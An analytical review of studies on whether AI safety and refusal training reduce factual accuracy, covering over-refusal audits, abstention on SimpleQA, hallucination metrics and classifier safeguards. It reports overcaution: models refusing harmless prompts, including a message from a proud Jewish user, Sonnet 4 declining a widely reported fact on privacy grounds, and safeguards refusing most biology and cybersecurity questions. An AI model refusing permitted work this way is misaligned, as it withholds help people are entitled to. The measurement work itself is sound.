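Comparisons of released models show no fixed relationship between safety and accuracy. Some models do well on both, some do badly on both, and some do well on only one. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of refusal training, because released models also differ in size, data and other parts of their training. They can still test the common assumptions that a model that often declines to answer must be good at declining the questions it would get wrong, and that a model that refuses many requests must be safe.

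### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for safety tests that mostly measure how capable a model is. They combined dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how strongly each safety test correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Calibration error and resistance to jailbreaks correlated much less with capability. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more.

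The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The same problem affects any claim that safer models are also more accurate. If a study measures safety with TruthfulQA and accuracy with an exam, the correlation is partly between two tests of knowledge, so it provides little evidence about refusals.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier. More recently, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* noted that gains in safety can reduce accuracy, and that developers have no framework for handling this trade-off. Huang and colleagues' reasoning models lost accuracy when they were made safer, but other experiments improved safety with almost no loss of accuracy, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

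### Over-refusal and harmful answers in 21 models

The largest recent comparison, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), measured how often 21 open models showed two failures of safety training: refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. Two language models sorted more than 7 million responses into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. The table shows results for five of the models on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

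| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata, a model from India, refused far more harmless prompts than the other models but still gave unsafe answers to 12% of the harmful ones. Refusing often therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Qwen refused fewer harmless prompts than Llama and also gave fewer unsafe answers, so a model doesn't have to refuse many harmless prompts to avoid harmful answers.

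Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about its vulnerability. But 21 models are too few to support that conclusion. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so there could be a moderate relationship in either direction.

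A correlation near zero can also result from two opposite patterns cancelling out. If models were equally good at recognising harm but differed in caution, the more cautious ones would refuse more harmful and more harmless prompts, producing a negative correlation. The correlation would be positive if models were equally cautious but differed in how well they recognised harm, because the worst at recognising it would both answer more harmful prompts and refuse more harmless ones.

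The correlation among the five models in the table is −0.04, close to the overall figure, but it is −0.60 without Airavata, which is bad at both tasks. One such model can mask a trade-off among the rest, though four models are far too few to establish that there is one.

Measurement error could also push the correlation towards zero. The two judges mostly agreed about over-refusals but disagreed substantially about which answers were harmful.

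Models from the same family tended to behave alike. On ToxiGen, a test based on hate speech, three generations of Llama models refused roughly 7–9% of harmless prompts and almost never gave unsafe answers, while Qwen models consistently refused few harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas take this to suggest that post-training shapes safety behaviour more than size or architecture does. Their explanation is plausible, but the differences between families were not statistically significant because each family had so few generations.

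Over-refusals also clustered by subject. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate. Llama-3-8B refused a message from someone who said they were proud to be Jewish. An average over-refusal rate can therefore look acceptable even when a model is much less useful to some groups.

### Why these correlations can't isolate refusal training

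The audit didn't measure whether the models' answers were factually correct. A test of factual accuracy would make the comparison more relevant here, but it still wouldn't show what refusal training does.

Suppose a small developer releases a model without refusal training. It gets 50% of factual questions right and refuses 40% of harmful requests. A large developer's model gets 80% right before refusal training, which lowers that to 78% and raises refusals of harmful requests to 95%. The safer of the two released models is 28 points more accurate, even though refusal training made it slightly less accurate.

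The bias can also make refusal training appear to reduce accuracy even if it has no effect. For example, a developer might add refusal training to a small model meant for children and leave it out of a large model meant for researchers.

Adjusting for model size would help only a little. Developers that spend more on safety may also have better data, more staff and stricter testing, and they rarely publish enough detail to adjust for all of that. A correlation across released models can suggest experiments but can't replace controlled comparisons, which avoid this problem by changing one part of the training. For example, when the Allen Institute removed the safety data from a Tülu model's fine-tuning, the safety score fell by 18 points and accuracy hardly changed.

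### Claude and OpenAI models in 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models. OpenAI (2025) ran two tests of factual knowledge on Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and several of its own models. In one, the models had to provide information about real people, such as a birth date or a short biography, and a single wrong detail made the whole response count as wrong. The other was SimpleQA. The models couldn't search the web in either test.

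The Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions and gave few wrong answers. OpenAI's o3 declined far less often. On the questions about people, it gave more than twice as many fully correct responses, but also more wrong ones.

On SimpleQA, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same selective risk (the error rate on the questions they answered), even though the Claude models declined many more questions.

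Two explanations fit this result. Suppose o3 answers 1,000 questions and gets 500 right, while a Claude model answers only 300 of them and gets 150 right. If the Claude model would also have got half of the other 700 right, it would have matched o3's 500 correct answers, and its choice of which questions to decline was no better than random. If it would have got only 70 of them right, it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, but it would have got just 220 of the 1,000 right, far fewer than o3.

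Testers could tell these apart by instructing the Claude models to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, or by comparing them with o3 when both answer the same share of questions.

OpenAI interprets the Claude models' high rate of declining to answer as a sign that they are aware of their uncertainty. Some evidence supports this. The questions about people that they did answer were often about well-known figures. On SimpleQA, they declined about a third of the history questions, where all the models did relatively well, and many more of the music questions, where nearly all the models did poorly.

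Within a subject, though, models that declined more questions weren't always better at choosing which ones to answer. Opus 4 declined 62% of the music questions and got half of the rest right, or about 19 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions. Sonnet 4 declined 81% and got only a quarter of the rest right, or about 5 right answers and 14 wrong ones.

These results don't show that safety training caused the Claude models to abstain so often. Anthropic had trained them directly not to guess, which is a simpler explanation. The safety results from the same exercise also suggest that abstaining and refusing harmful requests don't have a common cause, since o3 and o4-mini abstained less than the Claude models but generally resisted jailbreaks better. Errors by the automatic grader accounted for some of the gap in jailbreak resistance.

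This comparison is also limited because SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard for ChatGPT, and OpenAI notes that models trained to use a browser may do unusually badly without one. The questions were almost trivial for models of the time that could browse.

### A safety refusal on a test of facts

SimpleQA has a single category for declined questions, so it can count a safety refusal as an abstention. One question was about the building where a well-known Indian YouTuber got married in 2021. Opus 4 named the palace and was marked correct. Sonnet 4 declined to answer, citing safety and privacy, although the venue had been widely reported.

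Sonnet 4's reply doesn't show whether the model could have answered the question. It may have withheld the answer, or it may have cited safety when it had no answer to give. Either way, the reply went into the same category as Sonnet 4's response that it had no reliable information about the second video ever uploaded to YouTube.

On the YouTube question, Opus 4 explained why the second video is hard to identify and gave no title in the part of its reply that OpenAI quotes. The grader marked this as correct, so a cautious explanation can count as a right answer while a shorter admission of ignorance counts as declining. OpenAI chose these examples because they were surprising, so they don't show how common such cases are. Counting safety refusals separately would show how much of the 70% was related to uncertainty.

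### Models released in 2026

Newer models still differ in how readily they answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model with identical parameters. Fable has extra safeguards for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards for approved organisations.

On factual questions without web access, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, as is usual, about half of the additional answers were wrong. Whether the change is an improvement might depend on how easily the user can check the answers.

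In safety tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. A weaker general tendency to decline could explain why it both abstained less and handled harmful requests worse. Two unrelated changes in training could also explain both results, and one pair of models isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

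OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones, so safety can improve without more over-refusal. A simple increase in caution can't explain this result, because it would have raised refusals of harmless requests too.

### Who leads depends on the score

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* provides current figures on factual reliability. It tests models' recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The main result is a *net score*, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a declined question counts as zero.

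Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or partly answered the remaining 9%. The table lists such figures beside developers' reports of over-refusal. The earlier results are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, before Fable 5.2 was added to the ranking. The test has since dropped questions that had become too easy, so the earlier rows can't be compared with the current ones.

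| Model | Results | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Over-refusal, according to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Current | 79% | 12% | 9% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Current | At most 65% | 1–4% | At least 33% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Earlier | 67% | 24% | 9% | Rare, without the extra safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Earlier | At most 65% | At most 21% | At least 14% | Less than GPT-5.6 Sol |

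The limits for Gemini and GPT-6 Astra are calculated from their published scores and those of the models ranked above them. Even these rough figures show that the leading models differ in their balance of right and wrong answers. Fable 5.2 gives more right answers than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but also several times as many wrong ones.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads on another measure, the *hallucination rate*. Artificial Analysis defines this as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't get right:

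$$
H=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}.
$$

Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is only 4%, while Fable 5.2's is about 57% (12 ÷ 21). This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. About 13% of the answers Fable 5.2 gives are wrong, leaving out partial answers (12 ÷ 91). That figure is its selective risk, which measures how far a user can trust the answers it gives.

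A model can also have a low hallucination rate while knowing very little. LFM3-1.7B, which has fewer than 2 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. In the earlier results, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%. For example, a model that got 5 of 100 questions right and 1 wrong, and declined the other 94, would have a hallucination rate of about 1%. But one in six of its answers would be wrong, which is a higher selective risk than Fable 5.2's.

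Developers' rankings can change quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Anthropic's models led mainly because they hallucinated less, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well mainly because they were more accurate. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first in accuracy but only 15th at avoiding hallucinations, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Anthropic trained its models to refuse harmful requests throughout this period, so the presence of refusal training can't by itself explain the change.

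### Safeguards outside the model

A developer can also block requests without training the model to refuse them. With Claude Fable 5, separate programs called classifiers screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology before the model received it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another article in The Batch, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had set up a similar fallback.

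Safeguards like these don't change the model's parameters, so they can't reduce its ability or train it to recognise gaps in its knowledge. They can withhold correct answers, and they can affect selective risk only through which questions they remove.

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. Topics that trigger the safeguards are more common in benchmarks than in everyday conversations. When Artificial Analysis ran its Intelligence Index, Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. When Vals AI, another evaluator, tested Fable 5, the model refused nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions.

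Fable 5.2 works similarly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's apps normally send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2 with this fallback on, so its 79% accuracy may include answers from other models.

Fable and Mythos share the same parameters, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the 5.2 versions also share parameters. On a 70-task test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The difference is half a task, so it may be due to chance. The safeguards reduced overall performance on this test little or not at all, although they could still make the model much less useful to a biologist.

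### Whether a refusal counts as a failure

The effect of external safeguards on a model's score depends on how evaluators count the flagged questions. Vals AI published two sets of results for Fable 5, one that included Opus 4.8's answers to those questions and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8's answers were included. It scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

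The two scores also imply that the safeguards flagged between 38% and 44% of the questions. The share can't be higher than 44% because Fable 5 itself answered 56% of the test correctly, and it can't be lower than 38% because Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to another 38%. The table shows two other possible scores calculated from these limits.

| How flagged questions count | Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond |
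|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 answers them | 93% |
| As failures | 56% |
| Left out | 89–100% |
| As successes | 93–100% |

Fable 5's own answers are the same in every row, but each scoring rule suits a different purpose. The first score describes what people get in an app with the fallback, and the second describes what they get without it. Leaving out the flagged questions gives the accuracy of Fable 5's own answers, which is one minus its selective risk. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some tests of dangerous abilities because this gives a cautious upper limit on what a model could do without its safeguards.

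The safeguards triggered these refusals because of the questions' subject, not because the model was likely to answer wrongly, so it would be a mistake to treat them as abstentions. Opus 4.8 answered at least 85% of the flagged questions correctly, and Fable 5, the more capable model, could probably have answered most of them correctly too.

Counting refusals as failures matters much less on broader tests. When Vals AI did this, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, though an average over many subjects can hide a severe loss in one of them.

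Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate, like the share of all questions answered wrongly, can fall just because a model answers fewer questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right and 12% wrong, and declines 8%. If a faulty safeguard blocks a random tenth of the questions, the hallucination rate falls from 60% to 39%, even though 13% of the model's answers are wrong both before and after. The net score worsens, from 68 to 61, because the safeguard removes more right answers than wrong ones.

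Evaluators could avoid this confusion by publishing separate counts of right answers, wrong answers, abstentions, safety refusals and questions passed to another model. Readers could then calculate whichever score suits their purpose. Running the same test on Mythos 5 would also show how Fable 5 would have answered the questions it refused.
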